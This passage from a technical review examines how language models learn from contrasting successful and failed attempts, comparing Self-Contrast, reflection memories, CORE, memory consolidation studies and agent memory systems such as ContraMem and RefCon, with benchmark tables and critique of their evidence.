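Self-Contrast uses an average of 7.8 model calls per problem. With eight calls, one could instead collect eight answers and take the most common. The table compares these two methods and a third, in which the model reads all eight answers and writes a new one.

| Method | Calls | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | GPT-3.5, SVAMP | GPT-4, GSM8K | Llama-2-70B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
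| One answer | 1 | 76.6% | 79.8% | 93.9% | 52.6% |
| Review of one answer | 3 | 75.8% | 80.5% | 95.1% | 49.3% |
| Review of eight answers together | 9 | 75.8% | 81.1% | 93.3% | 53.7% |
| Majority vote over eight answers | 8 | 83.5% | 84.6% | 94.2% | 61.1% |
| Self-Contrast | 7.8 | 84.4% | 89.0% | 95.4% | 64.2% |

Having the model read eight answers together brought little benefit, so putting the alternatives into one prompt isn't enough. Self-Contrast beat voting in all four columns, but for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K it led by only 0.9 points, about 12 problems out of 1,319. With the smallest model, Llama-2-7B, voting did slightly better (21.4% against 20.5%), perhaps because that model is too weak to describe the differences between answers. Counting calls also underestimates the compute Self-Contrast uses, since its later prompts contain three full solutions.

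The comparison may also be unfair to voting, because voting needs varied answers to work and Zhang and colleagues set the randomness of the model's output low in all their experiments. Huang and colleagues tested majority voting on GSM8K with a slightly earlier version of GPT-3.5 and got 85.3% with six answers and 88.2% with nine, both higher than Self-Contrast's 84.4%. In the same tests, a debate between several copies of the model reached 83.2% with six answers and 83.0% with nine.

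Much of Self-Contrast's gain comes from variety among the answers it compares. When the researchers replaced the different approaches with repeated answers to one prompt, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 81.8%. Choosing the three answers at random instead of by clustering lowered accuracy to 76.4%, no better than a single answer. Leaving out the checklist lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The researchers did not test a majority vote over answers to the varied prompts, which would show how much comparing the answers adds beyond varying the prompts.

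Self-Contrast has two advantages that don't depend on this question. It can be used for tasks such as translation, where no two answers are identical and a vote is impossible, although the gains there were small and Llama-2-7B lost accuracy. It also turns fewer right answers wrong than an ordinary review does (11 compared with 52, for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K) and leaves fewer wrong answers uncorrected (186 compared with 269).

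### A memory of corrected mistakes

If a model makes the same error with every approach, it needs information from another source. Li and colleagues take this information from the memory that supplied the retrieved demonstrations in the previous section, which includes mistakes corrected by a stronger model. Their full method also uses the memory's entries to check an answer after the model has written it.

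To build the memory, the researchers run the model several times on each of up to 800 training problems with known answers. If at least one attempt is right, they store a correct solution. If all are wrong, a teacher model, GPT-5-mini, receives the question, the wrong solution and a reference solution. It explains the mistake, writes a corrected solution and sums up the lesson in a principle of fewer than 20 words. A filter removes entries whose corrected solution is wrong.

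The teacher also rewrites the wrong solution, because models often produce long solutions with several errors. The rewrite keeps only the mistake named in the explanation and the wrong final answer, which makes it close to Winston's near miss.

For a new question, a search program called Contriever finds ten promising entries, and a second program selects the three most relevant. Contriever compares embeddings that it learned through contrastive training. The search is the only part of this method that involves a contrastive loss.

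The model next checks its answer against the retrieved examples and judges it correct or incorrect. High measured uncertainty can overrule a verdict of "correct". If the answer fails the check, the model starts again from the question and the retrieved examples, without its failed attempt. On GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, GPT-3.5 reached 64.0% accuracy by starting afresh, compared with 53.6% by revising the old answer.

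### Results with and without an answer key

The researchers used the same nine sets of questions as for the demonstrations. When an answer key replaces the check, the model tries again only if its answer is wrong.

| Method | Answer key | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no review | No | 61.2% | 64.2% |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | No | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Reflection memory, check and fresh start | No | 69.9% | 68.1% |
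| Best of three attempts | Yes | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Reflexion, three rounds | Yes | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| Reflection memory, fresh start | Yes | 76.9% | 75.9% |

Self-Refine again made the models worse, by more than 10 points, which agrees with the results of Huang and colleagues. The reflection memory improved both models without an answer key. With an answer key, it beat Reflexion, although Llama did almost as well with five rounds of Reflexion, scoring 75.5%.

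The check's recall is the share of wrong answers it catches, and its precision is the share of the answers it flags that are wrong. Li and colleagues combine the two in a single F1 score, and their check scored higher than five others on four sets of questions. The results for GPT-3.5 on GSM-Hard allow a rough estimate of both recall and precision. The method repaired 46.6% of wrong answers when it used an answer key, which catches every error, and 38.6% when it used the model's own check. If the errors the check caught were as easy to repair as the ones it missed, its recall was about 38.6/46.6, or 83%.

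The check also led the model to change 4.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. On the same assumption, precision is therefore at most about 96%. The true figure is probably lower, because this count misses false alarms where the second attempt is also right. A competing method that prompts the model to think further when it is uncertain corrected 8.8% of wrong answers but made 14.0% of right ones wrong.

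Each question requires one answer, a check and at most one new answer. The method was faster than three or more rounds of revision with Self-Refine, though its prompts are longer because they contain the retrieved entries. This comparison leaves out the work of building the memory, which the researchers treat as a one-time effort spread over many questions.

### Whether a teacher's corrections count as self-correction

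When answering a question, the model checks and replaces its own answer without consulting an answer key or a stronger model. But an answer key has already identified the model's earlier failures, and a teacher has explained them. Because of this outside help, the method isn't intrinsic self-correction in the sense of Huang and colleagues.

The researchers tested how much the teacher matters by having other models, including Llama itself, write the corrections. The table shows Llama's accuracy on three sets of questions, with an answer key in every case.

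| Source of the corrections | GSM-Hard | Bamboogle | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, best of three attempts | 34.2% | 53.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 39.0% | 60.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.0% | 63.0% | 85.8% |

Llama's own corrections gave most of the benefit on the first two sets but little of it on the third. However, when Llama acted as its own teacher, its prompt included the reference solution and an instruction to keep the same final answer, so it only had to explain a known answer. For GPT-3.5 on GSM-Hard, removing the teacher lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 56.8%, more than any other change to how the memory was built.

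The wrong solutions contributed less than the teacher did. With an answer key, keeping only the correct solutions in the memory lowered the overall average from 76.9% to 75.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 75.9% to 74.3% for Llama. These drops of 1.2 and 1.6 points are an upper limit on what the contrast added, because the explanations and corrections were removed along with the wrong solutions. Leaving the wrong solutions in their original, rambling form lowered GPT-3.5's score on GSM-Hard by 5.4 points, so including a badly presented mistake may be worse than including none.

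A fair test of the review must also give the first answer the same help as the second, as Kamoi and colleagues recommend. When Llama was given the retrieved entries before it answered, without a later check, it scored 68.2%, compared with 68.1% with the check and fresh start, so its whole gain came from the relevant examples. The review did raise GPT-3.5's score from 66.0% to 69.9%, but about nine tenths of that gain came from GSM-Hard, where accuracy rose from 44.6% to 64.0%.

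That one large gain is hard to explain. The fresh start uses the same kind of prompt that scored 44.6% when GPT-3.5 used it for every question. If this prompt solved 46.6% of the problems that GPT-3.5 had got wrong with ordinary demonstrations, it must have failed on more than half of those GPT-3.5 had got right. Some other difference between the two set-ups probably contributed. The gain also depended on having problems of the same kind in the memory. When the memory was built from Llama's mistakes on a different set of mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's score on GSM-Hard with an answer key fell from 68.6% to 51.2%.

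## Writing lessons from a failed and a successful attempt: the CORE experiments

The reflection memory relied on a stronger model to explain mistakes and on reference solutions to correct them. CORE (Contrastive Reflection) needs neither, because the model writes lessons from its own failed and successful attempts and tests each lesson before storing it. The method is not intrinsic self-correction, because it still needs a verifier to determine which attempts succeeded.

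### The algorithm

Before any learning, the model attempts each training problem ten times without lessons. The share of successes is the problem's baseline, b. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a training problem, favouring those that the model often fails.
2. It looks for similar problems in its record of past attempts, retrieves lessons that went with them, and puts those lessons in the prompt.
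3. The model attempts the problem, and the verifier gives a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. The algorithm updates its estimate of how useful each retrieved lesson is and stores the attempt.
5. After a failure, it retrieves a successful attempt at the same problem or a similar one. The model reads both attempts and writes candidate lessons about what separates them.
6. The model tries the failed problem again with one candidate lesson at a time. A lesson enters the memory if the new attempt succeeds.

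Suppose the model follows Raphael's rule on 325 − 74 and gets 351, while the record holds a correct attempt, 436 − 82 = 354. The model might propose two lessons, "write the numbers in columns" and "borrow when the upper digit is smaller". If only the second lesson leads to the correct answer, 251, on the new attempt, only that lesson enters the memory.

This last step, called admission testing, partly makes up for a weakness in the pairs. Winston's teacher chose near misses that differed from an arch in one respect, but two long chains of thought differ in many respects, most of them irrelevant. The model has to guess which difference mattered, and admission testing tests each guess separately.

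The usefulness of a lesson depends on how much better the model does with it than without it. For each attempt, the algorithm computes

U = r − b

and credits the result to every lesson in the prompt. On a problem with a baseline of 0.3, a success counts +0.7 and a failure −0.3. On a problem with a baseline of 0.9, a success counts only +0.1 and a failure −0.9. A useless lesson therefore averages zero on both problems. A lesson that raises the success rate on the harder problem from 0.3 to 0.5 averages 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.2. Later retrieval takes account of this average as well as the similarity of the problems.

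### Results on four kinds of puzzle

The researchers tested the method on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with four kinds of puzzle. In matchstick arithmetic, the model repairs a false equation by moving matches. MathGAP contains word problems that require long chains of steps, such as problems about people passing objects to one another. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. ZebraLogic contains puzzles in which a list of clues determines who has what. For each task, the model learned from 5, 10 or 100 training problems and was then tested on 100 new ones. The researchers repeated each experiment three times.

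The experiments compared CORE with four other ways of learning from attempts. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, is the only one that changes the model's weights. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model reads its attempts and rewrites the instructions in its prompt, keeping a new version only if it scores better on a small batch of problems. Another baseline retrieves the most similar successful attempt and the most similar failed one, and shows both in full to the model with the verifier's feedback. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also stores past experience, but gives each memory a value based on the results of using it, and combines this value with similarity when choosing what to retrieve.

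The table shows accuracy on new problems after learning from ten, with the same budget of 2,100 attempts for every method that learns.

| Method | Matchsticks | MathGAP | Tower of Hanoi | ZebraLogic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 68.1% | 47.2% | 17.9% | 50.9% | 46.0% |
| GRPO | 63.7% | 40.0% | 12.0% | 53.3% | 42.3% |
| Retrieval of whole attempts | 62.7% | 59.0% | 24.3% | 49.3% | 48.8% |
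| MemRL | 64.7% | 71.3% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| GEPA | 69.3% | 79.0% | 31.0% | 57.0% | 59.1% |
| CORE | 90.7% | 83.0% | 42.3% | 71.7% | 71.9% |

CORE learned quickly. Its average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 71.2% in the first 350 attempts, 100 of which only measured the baselines. The remaining 1,750 attempts brought it to 71.7%, although the memory kept growing and ended with between 65 lessons (MathGAP) and 143 (matchsticks).

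A few training problems can be enough because a single lesson can apply to many puzzles. One lesson from matchstick arithmetic was that "converting a minus into a second = can create a three-part equality". For example, the Roman numeral equation VI − VI = VII is false, but moving one match from the VII to the minus sign gives VI = VI = VI. Someone who assumes that an equation has only one equals sign will never find this solution. The lesson's estimated usefulness was 0.14, meaning that attempts with it in the prompt succeeded 14 percentage points more often than the baselines predicted.

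The lessons are also short. CORE added about 920 tokens to each prompt, compared with 1,290 for GEPA, 32,700 for MemRL and 33,600 for retrieving whole attempts.

Across the four tasks and three training set sizes, CORE had the highest average in nine of the 12 conditions. Several of these leads are too small to be good evidence that CORE is better. It beat the next best method by 1 to 4 points on MathGAP, by 3 points on the Tower of Hanoi with ten training problems, and by less than 2 points on ZebraLogic with five. Its clearest wins were on matchsticks with five or ten training problems and on ZebraLogic with ten, where each lead was more than twice the standard error of the difference.

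CORE scored lower than MemRL on the Tower of Hanoi with 5 training problems (40.0% against 51.7%) and with 100 (42.7% against 72.7%), and lower than GEPA on ZebraLogic with 100 (66.3% against 70.7%). The large gap on the Tower of Hanoi is enough to put MemRL slightly ahead on average with 100 training problems (71.3% against 70.1%). MemRL's stored attempts may partly explain this gap, since they can include a complete sequence of moves, which a short lesson leaves out. MemRL's values also seem to matter, because retrieving whole attempts without them reached only 30.3%.

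CORE itself did not improve with more training problems. It averaged 71.2% with five and 70.1% with 100, so its advantage is largest when training problems are scarce.

The CORE researchers acknowledge that the small number of attempts limits their comparison with reinforcement learning. GRPO ended below the unchanged model in nine of the 12 conditions, probably because it received so little training. Its batch size and group size were both 10, so if each update used ten problems with ten attempts each, 2,100 attempts allowed only 21 updates. Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 attempts in their own experiments and note that other researchers have used hundreds of thousands. More attempts would not necessarily put GRPO ahead, since even with 24,000 it trailed GEPA by 6% on average across the six tasks they tested.

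### How much the contrast added

CORE could outperform the other methods because it compares attempts, or because it writes lessons, tests them and tracks which ones work. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran versions in which the model wrote its lessons after reading only a failed attempt or only a successful one. Another version kept the comparison but retrieved lessons by similarity alone. The gains below are averages over the four tasks with ten training problems.

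| Version | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Failed and successful attempt compared | 26.8 points |
| Failed attempt only | 23.4 points |
| Successful attempt only | 20.3 points |
| Attempts compared, but usefulness ignored in retrieval | 22.7 points |

Adding a successful attempt to the failed one raised the gain by 3.4 points, about an eighth of the total. Ignoring usefulness in retrieval lowered the gain by 4.1 points, slightly more than removing the successful attempt did. All three reduced versions still did better than GEPA, CORE's strongest competitor, so most of CORE's lead over GEPA does not depend on contrasting the two attempts.

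Even the 3.4-point difference is uncertain. The standard errors of CORE's results on the four tasks imply a standard error of about 1.3 points for its average. If the failures-only version varied as much, the difference between the two would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 14. These standard errors are rough estimates because there were only three runs per task. The full method was ahead at every later measurement during training, which is reassuring, but measurements of the same runs are not independent.

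Besides the comparison, the two versions differ in how many attempts the model can learn from. In one it reads a failure and a success, and in the other only a failure. Giving the model two failed attempts at the same problem, or two successful ones, would have controlled for this.

A single failed attempt also provides some contrast. Given that the attempt failed, the model may be able to work out what a correct solution would have looked like. Someone who knows how to borrow can find Raphael's mistake without seeing 251. If gpt-oss-120b can often do the same, a successful attempt adds little in those cases and should help most on problems where the model can't work out the correct approach. The published averages don't show whether the benefit was concentrated on those problems.

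The baseline that retrieves whole attempts includes a success and a failure in its prompts, much like the right and wrong demonstrations discussed earlier, but no lesson. With ten training problems, it gained only 2.8 points on average, while lessons written from successes alone gained 20.3 with a small fraction of the text. In these experiments, turning experience into tested lessons therefore mattered far more than having both a good and a bad example.

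Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, tested a similar contrast on other tasks. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, read a smaller model's attempts and edited a list of rules for the smaller model to follow. In the basic version, the strong model read one failed attempt at a time. In the contrastive version, the smaller model attempted each task three times, and the strong model read a success and a failure at the same task whenever the attempts included both. The table shows accuracy on new tasks.

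| Test | Smaller model | Failure only | Failure and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.3% | 86.3% |
| AppWorld, normal | GPT-5.4 Nano | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| AppWorld, challenge | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 69.1% | 72.4% |
| AppWorld, challenge | GPT-5.4 Nano | 80.7% | 81.4% |
| BrowseComp+ | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| BrowseComp+ | GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.0% | 50.7% |
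| RewardBench2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| RewardBench2 | GPT-5.4 Nano | 62.7% | 77.8% |

In AppWorld, a model writes code to operate simulated apps; in BrowseComp+, it does research on the web; and in RewardBench2, it ranks responses. In seven of the eight rows, the contrast changed accuracy by −0.1 to +3.3 points, about as much as in CORE. These differences are small for tests of this length, since 3 points on normal AppWorld is five tasks out of 168.

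The exception is GPT-5.4 Nano on RewardBench2, where the contrast added 15.1 points. Rules written from failures alone had lowered the model's score below its initial 67.2%. Vassilyev and colleagues suggest that seeing right and wrong rankings under the same rules shows which criteria predict a good response, whereas seeing only a failure can lead to a new rule that may be irrelevant. If they are right, a successful attempt is most useful for preventing bad lessons.

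The contrast looked more important when the researchers combined it with five other improvements, such as returning to tasks that the model had failed. Removing the contrast from the full combination lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on average, and by as much as 11.3. Part of this effect may come from attempting each task three times, which the contrastive version requires.

### What an admission test can detect

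Every version of CORE in the ablation kept the admission test, so the experiments don't show how much the test contributes. One success is enough to admit a lesson, so a useless lesson passes with probability b, where b is the probability that the model solves the problem without help.

Suppose half the candidate lessons are useless and the other half raise the chance of success to 0.8. If the baseline chance of success is 0.1, the share of admitted lessons that are useful is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. With a baseline of 0.3, it falls to 73%. On a problem that the model already solves 90% of the time, a good lesson might raise the chance to 0.95, and only 51% of admitted lessons would be useful, barely more than the 50% of candidates that were useful before the test. Favouring problems that the model often fails is therefore important for selecting useful lessons as well as for finding mistakes.

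In the example with a baseline of 0.3, requiring two successes would raise the share of accepted lessons that are useful from 73% to 88%. But it would also reject 36% of the useful lessons instead of 20%, and use more attempts. Neither version can detect a lesson that works only on the problem it came from, because both test the lesson on that problem.

The record of usefulness gives CORE a second chance to identify such lessons, but its estimates become accurate slowly. At a baseline of 0.3, the result of a single attempt has a standard deviation of 0.46. After 25 uses, the average still has a standard error of 0.09, almost as large as the usefulness of typical good lessons, such as 0.14 for the matchstick trick. The baselines add error because they come from only ten attempts per problem. Every lesson in the prompt also gets the same credit, so a useless one can look good if it often appears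 beside a useful one. Zhang and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in MemRL.

MemRL has a further difficulty that CORE avoids. It updates the value Q of a memory by the rule

new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

where α sets the size of each step. Q therefore tends towards the success rate of attempts that use the memory, without subtracting what the model would have achieved anyway. A useless memory that accompanies easy problems ends up with a high value. In MemRL's own experiments, success rates rose from 21.5% for memories with the lowest values to 88.1% for those with the highest. Some of that pattern would appear even if the memories had no effect. Still, about 12% of the memories with values above 0.9 came from failed attempts, so a method that stored only successes would miss some that may be useful.

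Other systems provide more direct evidence that it matters what enters a memory. For example, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that errors in stored attempts spread to later tasks in AgentDriver, a driving system based on a language model. When the system stored every attempt, it fell further and further behind a version with error-free memories. A strict filter made it slower at first, but it eventually caught up.

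*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) removed admission tests from a different memory method, which stores both corrections of failures and reminders of what worked. Without a memory, Qwen3.5-27B completed 61.2% of tasks in a simulated household. It completed 73.4% with an untested memory and 96.3% with a tested one, so testing accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. Leaving out either kind of memory lowered the result less than leaving out the tests did, to 86.8% without corrections and 83.8% without reminders.

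The effect was even larger in *PREPING* (2026), where a model practises on tasks it invents and a validator decides which attempts may enter its memory. Without this filter, the two AppWorld scores fell from 83.7 to 47.8 and from 70.2 to 26.8. Hiding the validator's other feedback from either part of the system lowered scores by less than 5 points. Invented tasks can be impossible to complete, so a filter has more to remove in *PREPING* than in CORE, whose training problems have known answers. These studies make it likely that admission testing accounts for a substantial part of CORE's gain, but they don't show how much.

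### Harm from rewriting lessons

Later updates can damage a memory even if each lesson was tested when it arrived. Many systems repeatedly ask a model to merge new experience into its existing notes, a process called consolidation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that consolidation can make a model worse at problems it could already solve.

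The first experiment used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without a memory. It then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, using the correct solution to update its notes after each one. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of them. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%.

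Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved makes some decline likely by chance, so a larger repeat of the experiment is more informative. It used 33 puzzles and ten complete runs. Average accuracy was 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. After ten passes, the model failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs, although each had been solvable without the notes.

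To find the cause, the researchers changed what the model could see and do during an update. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 updates.

| How the memory changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model can rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| It only adds lessons, but sees the old ones | 50.0% |
| It adds and deletes lessons without rewriting any | 64.0% |
| It only adds lessons and doesn't see the old ones | 70.0% |
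| The memory keeps the original attempts | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues identify rewriting as the most damaging step. Reading the old lessons appears to do more harm, since stopping the rewriting gained 6.8 points and hiding the old lessons gained another 20. An early mistake can influence every later lesson, even if nobody edits the original text. Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied, so advice for one kind of task misled the model on another.

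More capable models had the same problem. When four newer models managed their own memories, all of them improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without a memory, peaked at 80%, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, and was the only one of the four to finish above its starting point.

CORE avoids some of these risks. It adds separate lessons instead of repeatedly rewriting one document, keeps the original attempts, and writes each lesson from two attempts rather than from a summary of everything learned so far. Old lessons can still influence new ones, because they are in the prompt when the model makes the failed attempt in a pair. CORE's average accuracy stayed level between 350 and 2,100 attempts.

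Original attempts worked best on the ARC-AGI puzzles in one study but did poorly as a baseline for CORE in the other. They also worked well in a simulated household, where they raised GPT-5.4 Mini's success rate from 54% to 90%, while methods that wrote lessons reached between 58% and 85%. The results may differ because the household attempts came from experts and showed routines that a model can follow almost step by step, whereas CORE's baseline retrieved the model's own long reasoning about puzzles, including a failed attempt each time. A lesson is more useful when the next problem needs the same idea but different steps, as with the second equals sign in matchstick arithmetic.

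## Comparing an agent's successful and failed runs

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as searching a mailbox or ordering a product, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. An attempt at a task, usually called a run, can take dozens of steps. Two runs at the same task soon diverge because an early difference changes what the agent sees afterwards. If a failed run differs from a successful one in 20 ways, there are 2²⁰ − 1 possible explanations for the failure, or about a million, by Winston's argument about near misses. Most of the differences have no effect on the result.

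### Advice from successes and failures

Much of the recent work builds on *ReasoningBank* (2025), a memory method for agents. After a run, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes general advice, which goes into the prompt for similar tasks. According to Google Research's announcement of *ReasoningBank*, earlier methods either recorded every action, which made the general strategy hard to find among the details, or kept only routines from successful runs, which wasted the failures. The agent can also attempt the same task several times, and the model then compares the runs before writing its advice.

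In the original tests on web browsing and software engineering, *ReasoningBank* beat both kinds of older memory. Later comparisons by other researchers are less favourable. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, found that ReasoningBank raised success on simulated household tasks from 75.4% to 85.8%, but a memory of successful routines alone reached 95.5%. In a simulated online shop, the routines improved results and ReasoningBank did not. The use of failed runs may not explain these differences, because the two memories also differ in form. A routine lists steps, while ReasoningBank gives advice.

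*RefCon* (Prathama, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether comparing runs helps. On AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, an agent without a memory completed 63.8% of tasks. It completed 56.1% with ReasoningBank advice written from single runs and 67.3% with advice from comparing three runs. No answer key was available, so a model reading a single run could easily mistake a failure for a success and recommend the wrong strategy.

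### ContraMem: several models at the same task

*CONTRAMEM* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares runs by different models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each attempt the same 200 practice tasks once, and a verifier scores the results. The tasks come from GAIA2, a test in which agents use simulated apps whose contents can change while the agents work.

For each task, a program converts the three runs into a common format that records the order of actions, the changes made and the verifier's feedback. A model called the Reflector then looks for the decision that explains why the results differ, and turns it into a rule one level more general than the task. In one case, the user wants to delete certain emails but keep one, and the description of the one to keep fits several. In the failed runs, the agent notices the ambiguity and asks about it before deleting anything. In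 the successful runs, it first deletes the emails that are clearly unwanted, then asks about the rest. The resulting rule is to complete the part that is clear and ask only about the exception. It doesn't mention the particular emails, so it can apply to other mailboxes.

If all three runs fail, the Reflector may describe the failure or a way to recover, but it may not invent a way to succeed. Another model, the Curator, decides whether to add each new rule to the memory, merge it with an old rule, use it to narrow or correct an old rule, or ignore it. The memory also contains descriptions of how each app function behaves, drawn from all the runs. An agent working on a new task receives up to three rules and descriptions of the relevant functions.

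The table shows success on 200 new tasks. "Own runs" means the same system built its memory only from that model's runs, one per task, so it could not compare runs of the same task.

| Agent | No memory | Own runs | Three models' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5% | 50.5% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.0% | 51.0% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.0% | 40.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 18.5% | – | 35.5% |

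Qwen3.7 Plus contributed no runs, so the rules can help a model whose mistakes they weren't based on. Across all four agents, the memory turned 232 failures into successes (a repair rate of 38%) and 23 successes into failures (a harm rate of 12%). The harm came mainly from rules that made agents hesitate or ask for clarification when the right action was already clear. The agents hardly improved on tasks that depend on acting at the right moment. The three models that supplied the runs rose from 4.2% to 7.5% on these tasks, and did slightly better with memories of their own runs.

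For those three models, a memory of their own runs provided nearly three quarters of the average gain. Including the other models' runs added about 8 points, though only 1.5 for Claude. Further tests with GPT-5.5 on 120 of the tasks help explain these extra points.

| Memory | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Function descriptions only, from three models' runs | 60.8% |
| Rules only, from three models' runs | 66.7% |
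| Full memory, one GPT-5.5 run per practice task | 68.3% |
| Full memory, three GPT-5.5 runs per practice task | 70.0% |
| Full memory, one run from each of three models | 77.5% |

The function descriptions alone, which involve no contrast between success and failure, produced more than half of the full gain. Comparing three runs by GPT-5.5 instead of using one added only two successes in 120 tasks, while comparing runs by three different models added 11. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to blind spots that recur in every run by the same model, which also limit Self-Contrast.

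But the result doesn't show that the comparison itself was responsible. Claude may find a solution that GPT-5.5 never finds, and a rule written from Claude's run alone could pass that solution on. A control could have the Reflector read the same three models' runs separately. ACE, an older system that reads runs one by one and keeps a growing playbook of advice, is the closest to this control. It scored 44.2% after learning from the same runs. However, ContraMem reached 68.3% with only one GPT-5.5 run per task, so most of its lead over ACE must come from other parts of the system. One such part is the Curator, which removed a quarter of the rules and raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 65.0% to 71.9% on a slightly larger set of tasks.

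On AppWorld's normal test, the average success rate of three less capable models rose from 54.4% without memory to 63.3% with memory built from each model's own runs, and to 75.0% with memory built from all three models' runs. Adding the other models' runs accounted for more than half of the total gain, but the test had no control using three runs by one model, so some of that benefit may have come from having more runs.

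Deng and colleagues compare their method to contrastive learning on images, likening several runs of a task to several views of a picture. They call the analogy "conceptual, not algorithmic" because the method uses no embeddings or contrastive objective.

### RefCon: comparing without an answer key

ContraMem needs a verifier to identify successful runs for the Reflector, but RefCon does not. In RefCon, the agent attempts a task and revises its run twice, then a model compares all three runs to find which steps seem to have helped. A variant called DivCon uses only two runs and prompts the agent to take a different approach in the second. Prathama and colleagues tested these ways of producing advice in three memory systems. The table shows success rates on AppWorld with GLM-4.6, whose success rate without a memory was 63.8%.

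| Source of the advice | ACE | ReasoningBank | ReMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 59.6% | 56.1% | 63.7% |
| One run after revision | 64.3% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Three separate runs, compared | 63.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| Two different approaches, compared (DivCon) | 69.0% | 76.0% | 71.9% |
| Three successive revisions, compared (RefCon) | 72.5% | 71.9% | 74.3% |

RefCon's scores come from the agent's third try at each test task, after two revisions, whereas DivCon's come from the first try. Some of RefCon's gain therefore comes from trying again. DivCon beat advice from one run by 8 to 20 points without retries.

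A test on software repairs separates the two effects for RefCon. On the first try, the agent fixed 50.7% of the problems without a memory, 54.0% with ReasoningBank's comparison of separate runs and 57.3% with RefCon. Two revisions raised RefCon's result to 60.0%. The memory therefore helped even without revisions, but its first-try lead over ReasoningBank was fewer than two of the 50 problems. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the gains on AppWorld were smaller, and some memory methods made the agent worse.

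An answer key still helps. ACE reached 78.0% on AppWorld with one, compared with 72.5% for the best version without one. But an answer key can also hinder comparison. When ReMe had one, it compared separate runs only if their scores differed, and it reached 62.0%. Without one, it always compared the runs and reached 70.8%. Prathama and colleagues explain that requiring different scores often left ReMe with nothing to contrast.

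### A clean success and a clumsy one

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, form a pair even when every run succeeds. They score each run by

loss = (1 − y) + (1 − Q)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and Q measures how cleanly the agent worked:

Q = exp(−(length + invalid + repeated + early error))

The four terms, each between 0 and 1, penalize a long run, the share of actions that the environment rejects, the share that repeat what the agent has just done, and an early first error. Suppose two runs both succeed. One is short and has no errors, so Q = 1 and the loss is 0. The other is the longest of the group, at 16 steps, with no repeated actions and two invalid ones, the first at step 4. Its penalties are 1, 2/16, 0 and 1 − 4/16, which add up to 1.875, so Q = 0.15 and the loss is 0.85. The short run is therefore used as the positive example and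 the long one as the negative.

The length penalty is crude. When runs in a group differ in length, the longest always gets the full penalty of 1, even if it is only one step longer than the rest. The penalty can also apply to extra steps that are sensible checks.

For each practice task, the agent makes four runs with stored lessons and four without. If any run without lessons failed, a model compares failures with the best success, or with each other if no run succeeded. If all four succeeded but were clumsy on average, the model compares the clumsiest of them with the cleanest success from either group. The method also values the stored lessons by the difference in average loss between the two groups, so like CORE, it subtracts what the agent would have achieved without them.

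With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average success on household, shopping and science tasks rose from 58.2% without lessons to 85.3% with them. MemRL, the best of the older methods tested, reached 80.8%. On household tasks like those in training, the average run shortened from 18 steps to 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score by replacing it with success or failure alone, in a version of the method that doesn't show the agent complete example runs. Success on the same household tasks fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. But the score affects both which pairs are chosen and the value assigned to each lesson. When the agent ignored these values and retrieved lessons by similarity, success rose to 84.8%, so about half of the drop came from misleading values. The experiment doesn't show how much the pairs of successes contributed, because it changed the other pairs too.

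### Turning pairs into a direction

A written lesson helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to put two CDs in a safe. Its prompt contains the correct routine, but after it fails to pick up a second CD because its hands are full, it repeatedly tries to put away a CD it isn't holding. Instead of relying on written instructions, they change the agent's internal activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer while it reads and writes.

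The method records these numbers for successful and failed runs of the same task and looks for a direction that leads from failure to success. Averaging is the simplest way to find one. In this made-up example, the first number reflects how systematically the agent searches, and the second reflects which room it is in.

| Task | Success | Failure | Success minus failure |
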